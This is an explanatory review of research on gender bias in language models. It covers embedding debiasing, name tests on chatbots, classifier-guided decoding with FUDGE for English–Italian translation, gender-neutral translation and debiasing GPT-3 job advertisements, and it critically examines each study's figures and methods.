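Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction (the figures are invented). Removing these components lowers their similarity to 0.56, before a final rescaling. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other jobs that people associate with women.

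In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested this method and another that separates out gender while the embeddings are being trained. They took the 500 words that were most masculine and the 500 that were most feminine before treatment, leaving out words like "mother", and sorted them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' former gender 92.5% of the time with one method and 85.6% with the other, compared with nearly 100% without treatment. They also trained a new classifier on 1,000 words, and it predicted the former gender of 4,000 others with 88.88% and 96.53% accuracy, respectively.

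Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure bias but does not determine it, so removing the direction mostly hides the bias. The "neutral" label in BlenderBot has a comparable weakness, because it targets what the classifier detects, but names may affect the conversation through many other words.

Their result doesn't mean all the remaining structure is harmful. The supposedly neutral words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which belong near other words about women because of what they mean. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, add that "engineer" and "car" may both have masculine associations but also be related for reasons unconnected with gender. A perfect remedy would preserve that relation.

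Hall Maudslay and colleagues also developed the forerunner of name scrambling. They paired 2,500 women's names with 2,500 men's names of similar frequency and similarly strong gender associations, then swapped the names, along with words such as "he" and "she", in a random half of the training documents. This reduced the clustering of gendered words by 49% on average, far more than any other method they tried. Yet a new classifier still recovered the former gender of words 88.9% of the time on embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The good results of name scrambling in BlenderBot concern only what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show that the model had lost its associations with names.

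### Names in newer chatbots

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran a much larger version of the name test on ChatGPT, which can remember its users' names. They generated new answers to real users' requests under different names and had a language model compare the answers. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, where it exceeded 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1% with every newer model. Before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

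These figures can't be compared with BlenderBot's, because Eloundou and colleagues counted only harmful stereotypes, while Smith and Williams counted any difference. If ChatGPT tends to give women stories about heroines, that is bias by Smith and Williams' definition, but few people would call it harmful.

Language models still react to the gender of names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose the less typically male name, and gender had a stronger effect than age, popularity or race.

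### Gender from the surroundings

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, asked whether a stereotyped word can change a model's guess about a person's gender even when the word, unlike a name, has nothing to do with that person. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", followed by a request for the person's likely gender. The 124 stereotyped concepts also included jobs, sports and school subjects. For comparison, the model read a sentence without the concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

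They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small open models. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time when a concept associated with women was merely nearby, compared with 14.2% without it. Across all the concepts, the effect was 73% as large as when the person shopped at the store, did the job or played the sport.

In four of the open models, Chen and colleagues also measured the probability that the next word would be "she" or "he", without asking about gender:

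shift = log(P(she) / P(he)) with the concept − log(P(she) / P(he)) without it

For masculine concepts they reversed the sign, so a positive shift always means a move towards the stereotype. The calculation also included the words "female" and "male". The average shift was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept and 0.66 when the concept was only nearby. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun.

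Chen and colleagues attribute this to "semantic leakage", the tendency of a word in the prompt to influence unrelated parts of the output. In another experiment, their prompt said that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food. The mention of koalas still influenced the answers, and in four of the nine models the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same man.

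Some of their sentences are more relevant than intended. "Someone saw an online ad for a cosmetics store" is some evidence that the person is a woman, because advertisers target women with such ads. Someone who mentions a friend working as a midwife may also be somewhat more likely to be a woman, as many people have friends mostly of their own gender. But this can hardly explain the effect of waiting for a bus in front of a shop. The prompts were also very short, and many pushed the model to name a gender, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary conversation.

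If it does carry over, it limits what labels for individual speakers can achieve. Even if Martha's name no longer affected the chatbot's replies, a passing remark about a nail salon could still make the next stranger in the story a woman. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) cites earlier research that found no significant correlation between the standard measures of bias and measures designed for longer texts, including bedtime stories.

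## English to Italian translation with an adjustable classifier weight

Smith and Williams had to retrain BlenderBot for every remedy they tried. A classifier can also guide an unchanged model while it writes, with a weight, λ (lambda), that the user can adjust. *Reducing Gender Bias in NMT with FUDGE* (Lu, Aepli and Rios, 2023) tried this on translation from English to Italian, where women's sentences are often translated with masculine forms.

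The English sentence "I am sure" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. In Italian, a man says "sono sicuro" and a woman "sono sicura", so a translation program has to pick one. In Dinan and colleagues' scheme, this is the gender of the speaker ("as"). Translation is a cleaner test of control than asking a chatbot to sound feminine, which invites stereotypes. A woman who uses feminine forms for herself needs "sicura" whatever the topic, so each gendered word in the translation is either right or wrong.

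### From Bayes' rule to the next token

The method, FUDGE, comes from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, who used it for poetry, for keeping to a topic and for making translations more formal. Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token, and a the desired attribute, such as "the speaker is a woman". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate if the text is to have the attribute:

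P(w | x, a) = P(w | x) × P(a | x, w) / P(a | x)

The denominator doesn't contain w, so it is the same for every candidate. The program can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

P(w | x, a) ∝ P(w | x) × P(a | x, w)

This is the calculation from the nurse example, except that FUDGE's classifier estimates the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. A classifier trained only on whole texts would judge fragments poorly, so Yang and Klein cut every training text after each token and gave each fragment the whole text's label. If a woman said "Sono molto sicura" (I am very sure), then "Sono" and "Sono molto" also count as examples of a woman speaking. Men start sentences with "Sono" too, so the classifier learns not to favor either gender strongly until a more informative word appears.

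Forecasting lets the program prepare for a word it hasn't reached yet. In one poem from Yang and Klein's program, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" would have come before the tenth syllable, so the program wrote "pretty" first. To save time, Yang and Klein scored only the generator's 200 most likely tokens at each step.

### The weight as a dial

Lu and colleagues added the weight as an exponent on the classifier's probability:

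P(w | x, a) ∝ P(w | x) × P(a | x, w)^λ

At λ = 0 the second factor is 1, so the generator is unchanged. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and above 1 the classifier has more influence. Yang and Klein mention this option but did not use it, because the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the generator has written "Sono" and gives the next word an 85% chance of being "sicuro" and a 15% chance of being "sicura". The classifier puts the probability that the speaker is a woman at 30% after "sicuro" and 60% after "sicura". These figures are invented.

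| λ | "sicuro" | "sicura" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% |

The classifier favours "sicura" by two to one, so each step doubles the odds of "sicura" against "sicuro". The words change places at

λ = log(0.85 / 0.15) / log(0.60 / 0.30) ≈ 2.5

Setting λ to 5 treats the classifier's one clue as if it were five independent clues. A very good classifier wouldn't need this, because it would give a probability close to zero that the speaker is a woman after "sono sicuro", and λ = 1 would already rule out "sicuro". A high λ compensates for a classifier whose probabilities are too moderate, but it applies to every token, including those that have nothing to do with the speaker.

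### What other methods need from the generator

Three other well-known methods also steer a model without retraining it. One is PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019). It changes the generator's internal activations several times per token, each time in the direction that raises a small classifier's score. Users can also adjust the strength of these changes, and a strength of 0 restores the original model.

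GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier with a small language model trained to generate text under two opposite labels. It uses Bayes' rule to turn a token's probabilities under the two labels into a classifier score. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes two runs of the small model, whereas an ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. GeDi also raises the score to a power greater than 1.

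DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, uses two small language models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. It multiplies the generator's probability by the ratio of theirs, raised to a power α:

P(w | x) × (P_expert(w | x) / P_anti-expert(w | x))^α

| Method | What guides the text | What it needs from the generator |
|---|---|---|
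| FUDGE | Classifier that forecasts the finished text | Output probabilities and the same division into tokens |
| PPLM | Word list, or small classifier that reads internal activity | Full access to the internal activity, including gradients (how the score responds to small changes in it) |
| GeDi | Small language model with two opposite labels | Output probabilities and the same division into tokens |
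| DExperts | Two small language models | Output probabilities, even if only for the likeliest tokens |

A method's entry in the last column determines whether it works with a commercial model available only over the internet. DExperts lowered the toxicity of a small version of GPT-3 even though OpenAI supplied only the 100 highest probabilities at each step. PPLM could not have done this, and it is also slow. In a test by Krause and colleagues, a model that normally took 0.06 seconds per token took 0.10 with GeDi and 3.1 with PPLM.

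*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists PPLM under classifier guidance, DExperts under contrastive methods, and FUDGE under methods guided by rules or search. The placement of FUDGE is odd because it uses a classifier. The survey describes control during generation as more stable than prompting, though it often takes a lot of tuning. Most of the work covered concerns falsehoods, safety, reasoning and speed, and the survey lists bias among the remaining gaps.

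### Parliamentary speeches and TED talks

Lu and colleagues used a small version of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, as their generator. They trained it for translation on 1.2 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, where men had spoken twice as many of the sentences as women.

The training data for the classifiers came from Italian parliamentary debates in which the speaker's gender is on record. It included only sentences containing an adjective or a participle (a verb form such as "andato" or "andata", "gone"), since Italian can mark the speaker's gender on these. That left 45,800 sentences by women and as many by men. One classifier learned to recognize women's sentences and the other men's, and the program used the one that matched the speaker.

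The test used MuST-SHE, a collection of TED talk sentences introduced in *Gender in Danger?* (2020). Each sentence has at least one gender-neutral English word that needs a masculine or feminine form in translation. The form depends on the gender of either the speaker or someone the speaker mentions. Lu and colleagues used 1,073 sentences, of which 656 are in the first person.

The table shows how often words that should have been feminine were feminine. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

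| λ | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.4% | 35.4% | 11.4% | 27.2 |
| 1 | 43.7% | 42.9% | 12.8% | 27.1 |
| 2 | 60.6% | 61.2% | 13.2% | 27.0 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 55.1% | 10.8% | 26.9 |
| 4 | 70.1% | 61.2% | 11.8% | 26.5 |
| 5 | 71.0% | 61.4% | 17.1% | 26.2 |

*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) scores MuST-SHE by counting only the words that a program produced in one gender or the other, so a result below 50% means that the wrong gender was more common than the right one. Lu and colleagues describe their accuracy as a share of all the gendered words in the human translation, but their generator could hardly have scored 97.6% on masculine nouns with a BLEU of 27 if every different word choice counted as an error. They probably excluded different word choices too. If so, the unguided model made nearly three out of four of these verbs masculine.

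The classifier reversed that for verbs and adjectives. Most of the benefit came by λ = 2, where verbs had gained 33 points and adjectives 26, with a loss of only 0.2 BLEU. Adjectives gained almost nothing more between λ = 2 and λ = 5. Accuracy was still much lower for women's sentences than for men's. At λ = 5, 96.6% of masculine verbs were right with the masculine classifier, and the gap between masculine and feminine verbs had shrunk from 60 points to 26.

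The improvement that Lu and colleagues also report for nouns is doubtful. The published percentages fit counts of four to six correct nouns out of 34 to 39, and if those are the counts, the whole gain from λ = 0 to λ = 5 is two nouns. Lu and colleagues say the scores are low because members of parliament seldom refer to themselves with a noun, as in "I'm a doctor", and most nouns for people refer to somebody else. The filter may also have contributed, because it selected sentences for their adjectives and participles and ignored nouns.

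They also checked whether words that belong together, such as an article, adjective and noun, agreed in gender. The share of feminine phrases that were consistent and correct rose from 45.5% to 63.6%, and the share that were consistently masculine halved to 18.2%. These percentages are consistent with a total of about 33 phrases, so the improvement may again reflect only a handful of cases.

### A gender tag that did very little

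Lu and colleagues trained a second generator using the control-token method, which tags every English sentence with the speaker's gender. Without a classifier, it got 27.3% of the feminine verbs right, compared with 27.4% for the generator without tags. Its accuracy on adjectives was less than a percentage point higher.

The tag described the speaker, and most sentences contain no word that depends on the speaker, so the model may have learned to ignore it. The labels in the fantasy game, which drastically changed the chatbots' wording, instead described the words in each reply.

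How the model is trained seems to matter as well. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, gave the speaker's gender to a single speech translation model. When they trained the model from scratch, it chose the right gender more often than separate models for women and men, by up to 12.9 points for feminine forms. When they started from an existing translation model, the results were not competitive. Lu and colleagues also started from an existing model, though not one built for translation.

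Combining the tag with the classifier gave no clear advantage. At λ = 5, adjectives (66.0%) were somewhat better than with the classifier alone, but verbs (62.9%) were worse, and only 44.7% of the feminine phrases were fully correct.

### From "medio" to "media"

A high weight can also change words that have nothing to do with the speaker. One woman in the test said, "The internet is a medium". The human translation uses "un mezzo", a masculine noun. The tagged generator had already mistranslated this as "un medio", which Lu and colleagues translate as "middle finger". At λ = 4, the classifier changed it to "un media", which they call overcorrection because "media" is a feminine form that means "average".

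The internet is not a person, and "mezzo" is masculine no matter who says it. But adjectives that end in -a are more common in women's sentences about themselves, and the classifier presumably learned to favour the ending itself. It left the masculine article "un" in place, so the result isn't even grammatical as a feminine noun. (Italian also uses "media" for the mass media, which may have made the word more likely.)

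A high λ turns slight preferences like this into strong ones. If the classifier gives two words 0.55 and 0.45, it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 1.22 at λ = 1. At λ = 5 it multiplies them by (0.55 / 0.45)⁵, or about 2.7, which is enough to overturn many of the generator's correct choices.

Lu and colleagues give only this one example and did not count how often it happened. The fall in BLEU is indirect evidence of other damage. Correcting "sicuro" to "sicura" should raise BLEU, since the human translation also uses feminine forms. The score fell, so losses elsewhere must have outweighed the corrections. However, BLEU doesn't reward every correction. In another example, the guided model's "sicura" was as good as the human translator's "certa" but did not raise the score. Lu and colleagues blame the small amount of training data, which made the classifiers worse than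 the generator at recognizing fluent Italian.

They don't report separate results for words about other people either. A woman who talks about her father needs masculine words for him, and a classifier that favours feminine endings could change those too.

### Grammar or topic

The labels recorded whether the speaker was a man or a woman, so the classifiers could have used any difference between men's and women's speeches to predict them. In "la legge è stata approvata" (the law was passed), the participle is feminine because "legge" is. The sentence would pass the filter, but its grammar gives no clue to the speaker's gender. If women in that parliament spoke more about schools and men more about defence, the classifier could learn to use the topic instead of the grammar, just as the Wikipedia classifier probably learned that conductors are usually men.

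Two facts suggest that grammar played a large part. First, the classifiers learned from parliamentary debates, but the test used TED talks, where many political topics would not help. Second, the English original largely fixes the topic of a translation. A topic such as schools raises the classifier's score for both "sicuro" and "sicura", and the rescaling removes this shared effect.

Topic can still weaken the control. Suppose the earlier example opened with words about a subject so typical of women that they alone made the classifier 95% sure that the speaker is a woman. If the clues are independent, the scores after "sicuro" and "sicura" become 0.89 and 0.97 instead of 0.30 and 0.60. Their ratio is only 1.08, and λ would have to be above 20 to make "sicura" the more likely word. A woman would then be more likely to get masculine forms when she talks about a stereotypically feminine subject.

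The classifier also does not use the English sentence. The exact formula for translation would use P(a | x, w, s), where s is the English sentence, but FUDGE leaves out s. Yang and Klein justify this by assuming that the attribute is independent of the English sentence's meaning. That is reasonable for formality, but a gender classifier needs the English sentence to determine whether a word describes the speaker, another person or the internet.

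Lu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the classifiers. Testing them on pairs such as "sono sicuro" and "sono sicura", and on "la legge è sicura", would show whether they had learned to detect agreement with the speaker or just the letter "a".

### Training text chosen by its grammar

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, avoided much of this problem by searching web pages for sentences in which the grammar marks the speaker's gender, such as the Spanish "Soy nueva en esta zona" (I'm new to this area, said by a woman). They therefore didn't need to know who wrote the sentences. For each of three languages, they trained one language model on the feminine sentences and one on the masculine ones.

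Their translation program takes recorded English speech as input, and they combined the models while it was writing:

score(w) = log P(w | speech) − β₁ log P_internal(w) + β₂ log P_gender(w)

P_gender comes from the language model for the speaker's gender. P_internal represents what the translation program tends to write regardless of the recording. Fucci and colleagues estimated it by feeding the program an average of all its training recordings. If the program tends to write "sicuro" after "sono", subtracting this term cancels part of that tendency. Apart from the separate weights, the formula has the same form as DExperts, with the program's own masculine bias as the anti-expert.

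In Italian, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 74.9% for feminine forms and from 77.3% to 84.9% for masculine ones. For feminine forms, this was slightly better than retraining a separate model for each gender (73.3%). BLEU stayed about the same, and words about people other than the speaker were no less accurate than before. Speed fell by about 40%. These results don't show whether grammatical selection is better than labels by speaker, because Lu and colleagues used written text, a different generator and a different mix of test sentences.

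Feminine translations again needed larger classifier weights than masculine ones. This may be partly because of how programs split words into tokens. In the Spanish data, "maestro" (male teacher) was one token but the rarer "maestra" was two, which makes the feminine form harder for a model to learn.

### Who supplies the gender

As with the chatbots' "to" labels, someone has to know the gender in advance, in this case the speaker's, to choose between the feminine and masculine models. For TED talks, annotators took it from the pronouns in the speakers' public profiles. Fucci and colleagues stress that these pronouns show how people agree to be referred to in English, which may not match their identity and may change. A parliament also has such records, but a website that translates a pasted email would have to ask for the writer's gender or offer both versions.

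Speech translation programs can instead guess the speaker's gender from the voice, and ordinary ones already do so to some extent. This fails people whose voice doesn't match what listeners expect, including some transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. Fucci and colleagues simulated such speakers by pairing men's voices with feminine target sentences and women's voices with masculine ones. With a man's voice, the original program used the requested feminine forms only 26.1% of the time on average across three languages. Their method raised this to 58.1%, so the voice still had a strong influence.

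Neither method does much for non-binary speakers. Lu and colleagues had data only for men and women, and setting the classifier weight to 0 brings back the masculine default. Fucci and colleagues propose a third language model for non-binary forms, but know of no suitable speech data.

FUDGE might offer another way to produce gender-neutral wording, since it can combine several classifiers. If p is the probability that a woman is speaking, multiplying the scores of the feminine and masculine classifiers gives p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, when the wording doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. In principle this would favour sentences like "non ho dubbi" (I have no doubts), which suit any speaker. Lu and colleagues did not try this. It could work only if the generator already ranked such wording among its likely candidates, because the classifiers can only reorder those candidates.

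### Translating without gender

Translators can often avoid gendered wording, and Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested whether language models can too. Their dataset, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences state a gender, for instance with "he" or "Mrs", which the translation should keep. The rest do not and should be translated neutrally.

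Gender-neutral translation into Italian is difficult because so many Italian words have gendered endings. The usual translation of "pensioners" is the masculine "i pensionati". Three professional translators instead wrote "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people), "chi percepisce una pensione" (those who receive a pension) and "le persone in pensione" (people in retirement). When three translators neutralized the same Italian sentence, their solutions were identical in only 13.5% of cases, so a measure like BLEU would give a lower score to a model whose solution was equally good but different from the reference.

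A classifier that relies on word endings would also fail here. Every word in "le persone pensionate" is grammatically feminine because the noun "persona" is, though it can refer to anyone, like the German "Person". Lu and colleagues' feminine classifier might well have rewarded the phrase as if it referred to women.

Savoldi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as the judge. It had to list every phrase about people, decide whether each one conveyed a social gender rather than a grammatical one, and then label the whole translation. A translation counted as gendered if it had at least one gendered phrase. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 92% of 1,000 translations, and the rate for Italian was also 92%.

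Five open models from 2024 had to state whether each English sentence called for a gendered or a neutral translation, and then write the translation. They were good at choosing the label, with F1 scores (here a measure of correct labels, up to 1) between 0.88 and 0.94 for Italian. But after correctly writing "neutral", they often produced a masculine translation. For many combinations of model and language, a neutral label was followed by a neutral translation less than half the time. Results were best for German and Spanish and weakest for Italian and Greek. The Greek translations were also worse in general, but the Italian ones were otherwise good.

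Larger models did better, and detailed instructions with examples helped them most. Newer models may have closed much of the gap. Savoldi and colleagues measured how much each part of the input contributed to the output of Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the five models. The model wrote the label "neutral" before translating, and this label contributed about equally whether the translation was neutral or gendered. The model seems to have chosen the label separately, without using it to control the translation.

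Neutral wording also differs from language that makes non-binary people visible, for example through new word endings. The instructions ruled out such endings, so mGeNTE doesn't measure how well the models would serve someone who uses them.

A neutral version can lose the point of a sentence, as with the headline about men and housework. In one sentence, a speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. The translators also had to write neutral versions of the gendered sentences for comparison, and one Italian version replaces "we women" with "people like me". A good translation should keep the reference to women. On sentences with a stated gender, the five models consistently used the right gendered forms.

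## Job advertisements: selecting text by a gendered-wording score

A developer can also use a score to choose between finished texts, without changing how the generator picks each word. Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) selected training data this way in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*. They scored real job advertisements for masculine wording and continued training GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, on the ads with the lowest scores. The title refers to an ad that GPT-3 wrote without this extra training, which began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed".

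Few ads are as blatant as that one. Gender marking in job ads is mostly statistical, with masculine-coded words such as "competitive" and "dominant" and feminine-coded words such as "supportive" and "interpersonal". Removing such words is useful only if they affect who applies, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Whether the wording affects applicants

The best-known evidence comes from Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. They first counted words from a masculine and a feminine list in real ads. In 493 Canadian ads, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs such as plumber and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs such as nurse (0.40 standard deviations apart). In 3,640 ads for student placements, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91% (0.24 standard deviations apart). The share of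 feminine words did not differ significantly in either sample.

Gaucher and colleagues then wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each of six ads and showed them to students. The masculine version described a hospital as "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and the feminine one described it as "committed to providing top quality health care". The table shows the average answers from three experiments, with appeal on a scale from 1 to 7.

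| Participants | Question | Masculine version | Feminine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 students | Share of women in the job | 43% | 49% |
| 63 women | Appeal of the job | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| 33 men | Appeal of the job | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| 118 women, one ad for an estate agent | Appeal of the job | 3.86 | 4.34 |

The men's preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the last experiment, the difference in appeal was about 0.4 standard deviations. The women who read the masculine version also expected to fit in less well, but were about as confident that they could do the job. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that masculine wording makes women feel they don't belong, rather than making them doubt their skills.

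The experimental ads were far more gendered than real ones. On average, 8.4% of the words in the masculine versions came from the masculine list, against about 1% in real ads. The gap in masculine wording between the two versions was about 30 times the gap between Canadian ads for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. If the effect on appeal is proportional to the gap, the gap in real ads would change appeal by less than 0.02 points. The experiments also had no neutral version, so they can't show whether masculine words put women off or feminine words attracted them.

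Later results are consistent with a small effect. Seong and Parker (2023), in *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?*, repeated the study and found the effect for start-ups but not for established firms. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied job seekers' behavior on a recruiting website, with data on close to 300,000 postings and more than 590,000 inquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. Women were slightly more likely to respond to feminine wording, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The effect was also negligible when Castilla and Rho varied the wording of a single listing in an experiment.

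Explicit marking may have more influence, at least while neutral wording is rare. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomly chose half of more than 2,000 ads on a Latin American job site for technology workers. The site's staff rewrote these in gender-neutral Spanish, for example by changing "ingeniero" (male engineer) to "ingeniera/o". Overall, the share of women among the applicants did not change. But in the quarter of ads whose neighbours on the site were least often rewritten, the share rose by 3.7 percentage points; the average for unchanged ads was 14.6%.

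Del Carpio and Fujiwara propose that women take neutral wording as a sign of a welcoming employer, and that this wording stops being informative when all employers use it. If the same is true of words like "competitive", one company could gain from a debiased ad generator, but only until its competitors used the same program.

Software also reads job ads. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models play a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited candidates with identical qualifications. Women's ratings averaged 6.72 for ads with masculine wording and 7.53 for ads with feminine wording, while men's averaged 6.85 and 7.11.

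The models rated women and men almost equally for the masculine ads, and the larger gap, for the feminine ads, was in women's favour. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless describe the result as a penalty for women. The feminine ads were also for different jobs, such as patient care coordinator instead of sales strategist. When the models did not see the job title, 0.69 of the 0.82-point difference in women's ratings remained, but the description presumably still revealed the kind of job.

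### Six word lists and one score

Borchers and colleagues did not want to depend on a single list of gendered words, so they started with six measures. Each is the share of an ad's words that belong to one of these groups:

- masculine words from Gaucher and colleagues' list
- feminine words from the same list
- superlatives, because earlier research had found differences in how recommendation letters praise men and women
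- words from a list of 2,311 that researchers had rated for how gendered they are
- verbs that imply power or initiative, such as "dominates"
- words with a high rating for pleasantness, emotional intensity or dominance

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together. The first component is the weighted combination of the six measures that varies most from ad to ad. The second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In the real ads, the two components accounted for 28% and 18% of the variation, less than half in total.

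Several measures pointed in a similar direction, which Borchers and colleagues interpreted as masculine wording. They kept four and took a simple average:

score = (masculine words + superlatives + gender-rated words + pleasant, intense or dominant words) / (4 × all words)

Suppose a 100-word ad contains 2 masculine words, 1 superlative, 8 gender-rated words and 13 words from the last group. Its score is 24 / 400 = 0.06, which is close to the average of 0.059 for GPT-3's untreated ads. A word that belongs to several groups counts once in each.

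The formula gives every match the same weight, however serious it is. Untreated ads averaged 82 words, so calling the carpenter "handsome" would add only about 0.003 to the score for each list that contains the word. A pleasant word can raise the score because Borchers and colleagues associate negative and passive words with stereotypes about women. An ad that calls the workplace happy could score as more masculine than one that doesn't mention the atmosphere.

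Feminine words have no place in the formula, because Borchers and colleagues found their role in the second component hard to interpret. An ad for a nurse could therefore become more stereotypically feminine without any penalty. In *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues (2022) instead let feminine words offset masculine ones. If an ad has more masculine words than feminine ones, one part of their score is

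(masculine words − feminine words) / masculine words

An ad with six masculine and three feminine words scores 0.5, and adding three more feminine words brings the score to zero. The rationale for balancing the words is that an employer may need someone ambitious, and "ambitious" has no good neutral substitute. One score is meant to reduce masculine words and the other to balance them with feminine ones, so adding "considerate" to an ad can improve one score without a similar effect on the other.

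### Prompts and selected training data

Borchers and colleagues chose 15 jobs, partly by asking GPT-3 for the gender of people who do them. Five were jobs that the model almost always gave to men, such as plumber, five were jobs it gave to women, such as nurse, and five were mixed. They collected 85 real ads for each job from a British website in January 2022, then compared several ways of generating new ones:

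1. *Plain prompts.* Nine prompts simply asked for an ad, in slightly different words.
2. *Prompts about bias or diversity.* Nine others asked for an unbiased ad or said that the company wanted a diverse workforce.
3. *Further training on real ads.* One version of GPT-3 trained on 1,163 real ads for all the jobs, another on the lowest-scoring 10% for each job (127 ads), and a third on the highest-scoring 10% (125 ads).

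They also wanted the ads to look real. A simple classifier estimated the probability that a person had written each ad, and three people judged a sample of 30 ads from each condition. The last column shows how many of these ads the majority judged to be real.

| Source of the ads | Change in score from plain GPT-3 | Average probability of being real | Judged real by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | – | 0.00 | 0% |
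| Prompts about bias or diversity | −1.3% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Real ads | −15.4% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Training on all real ads | −17.1% | 0.98 | 95% |
| Training on low-scoring ads | −41.8% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Training on high-scoring ads | +9.0% | 0.96 | 90% |

The prompts about bias made almost no difference on average. The figures from Borchers and colleagues show a marginal improvement over plain prompts, although they call the result marginally worse. A request for an ad without gender bias led to the highest score of all 18 prompts, 0.063. The lowest, 0.046, came from a prompt saying that the company was focused on hiring minority groups.

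That prompt may have lowered the score by changing what the ad was about. In one case GPT-3 wrote an invitation to artists "of color" and hardly described the job. Another prompt asked for a gender-neutral ad for an engineer, and the model added "This is a gender neutral job ad." Neither reply shows that the model had detected the masculine wording it was supposed to avoid.

The 41.8% reduction combines the effect of selecting ads with the effect of training on real ads at all. Compared with training on all the real ads, training on the low-scoring ones reduced the score by about 30%, and training on the high-scoring ones raised it by about as much. The low- and high-scoring sets were almost the same size, so the difference in their effects must come from the choice of ads.

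A little over a hundred examples were therefore enough to change GPT-3's style, but they also introduced some problems. When prompted for a plumber ad, one of the retrained models wrote an ad for a hospital nurse. An ad for an engineer required someone "willing to work as a Christian", and another repeated the word "bonus" dozens of times.

### What the lower score leaves open

Borchers and colleagues used the same score to select the training ads and to judge the results, which they name as a limitation. A model trained to imitate low-scoring ads should produce low-scoring ads, whatever the score measures. The result is therefore good evidence that selection works as a method of control, but showing that the generated ads were less biased would require a separate measure.

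Length is another problem, because the score is an average per word. After training on real ads, GPT-3's ads averaged 260 words instead of 82 and included details such as salaries and required experience. Suppose an 82-word ad with a typical 19 matches with the four lists gains 178 words about pay, hours and the closing date, none of which are on the lists. Its score would fall by about two thirds, although every masculine word is still there. Selecting the lowest-scoring real ads may similarly have favoured those with a lot of practical information. Reporting the number of masculine words per ad would help to separate the effect of added text from that of changed wording.

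The choice of measures is also less well founded for generated ads than for real ones. The four measures were treated as signs of one masculine tendency because they rise and fall together in human writing. When Borchers and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis on GPT-3's ads, which the score was used to evaluate, the components from the real ads did not recur.

Other programs that score job ads have similar difficulties. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) tested four such programs from the German market, three of them commercial, on about 160,000 ads. All four draw on much the same psychological research, including Gaucher and colleagues' work, yet their results differed considerably. Small technical decisions affect the result, such as whether a program can distinguish "kind" meaning "caring" from "kind" meaning "type". Nobody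 can say which program is right, because there is no collection of ads with measurements of how many people the wording excluded.

Borchers and colleagues did not study applicants either. They point out that even neutral wording might discourage some group, and that a fair test would require data on who applies. Given the weak effects that Castilla and Rho found, a 41.8% reduction in the score might not measurably change how many women apply.

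### Advertisements from newer models

The GPT-3 results are from early 2022, and the failure of prompting may not apply to current models, which follow instructions much better. In Kazemi and colleagues' scripts, asking models not to default to a male protagonist made most of them overshoot towards women. But a similar request could affect words like "competitive" differently, since a model can easily change a character's gender without identifying which of its adjectives are gendered.

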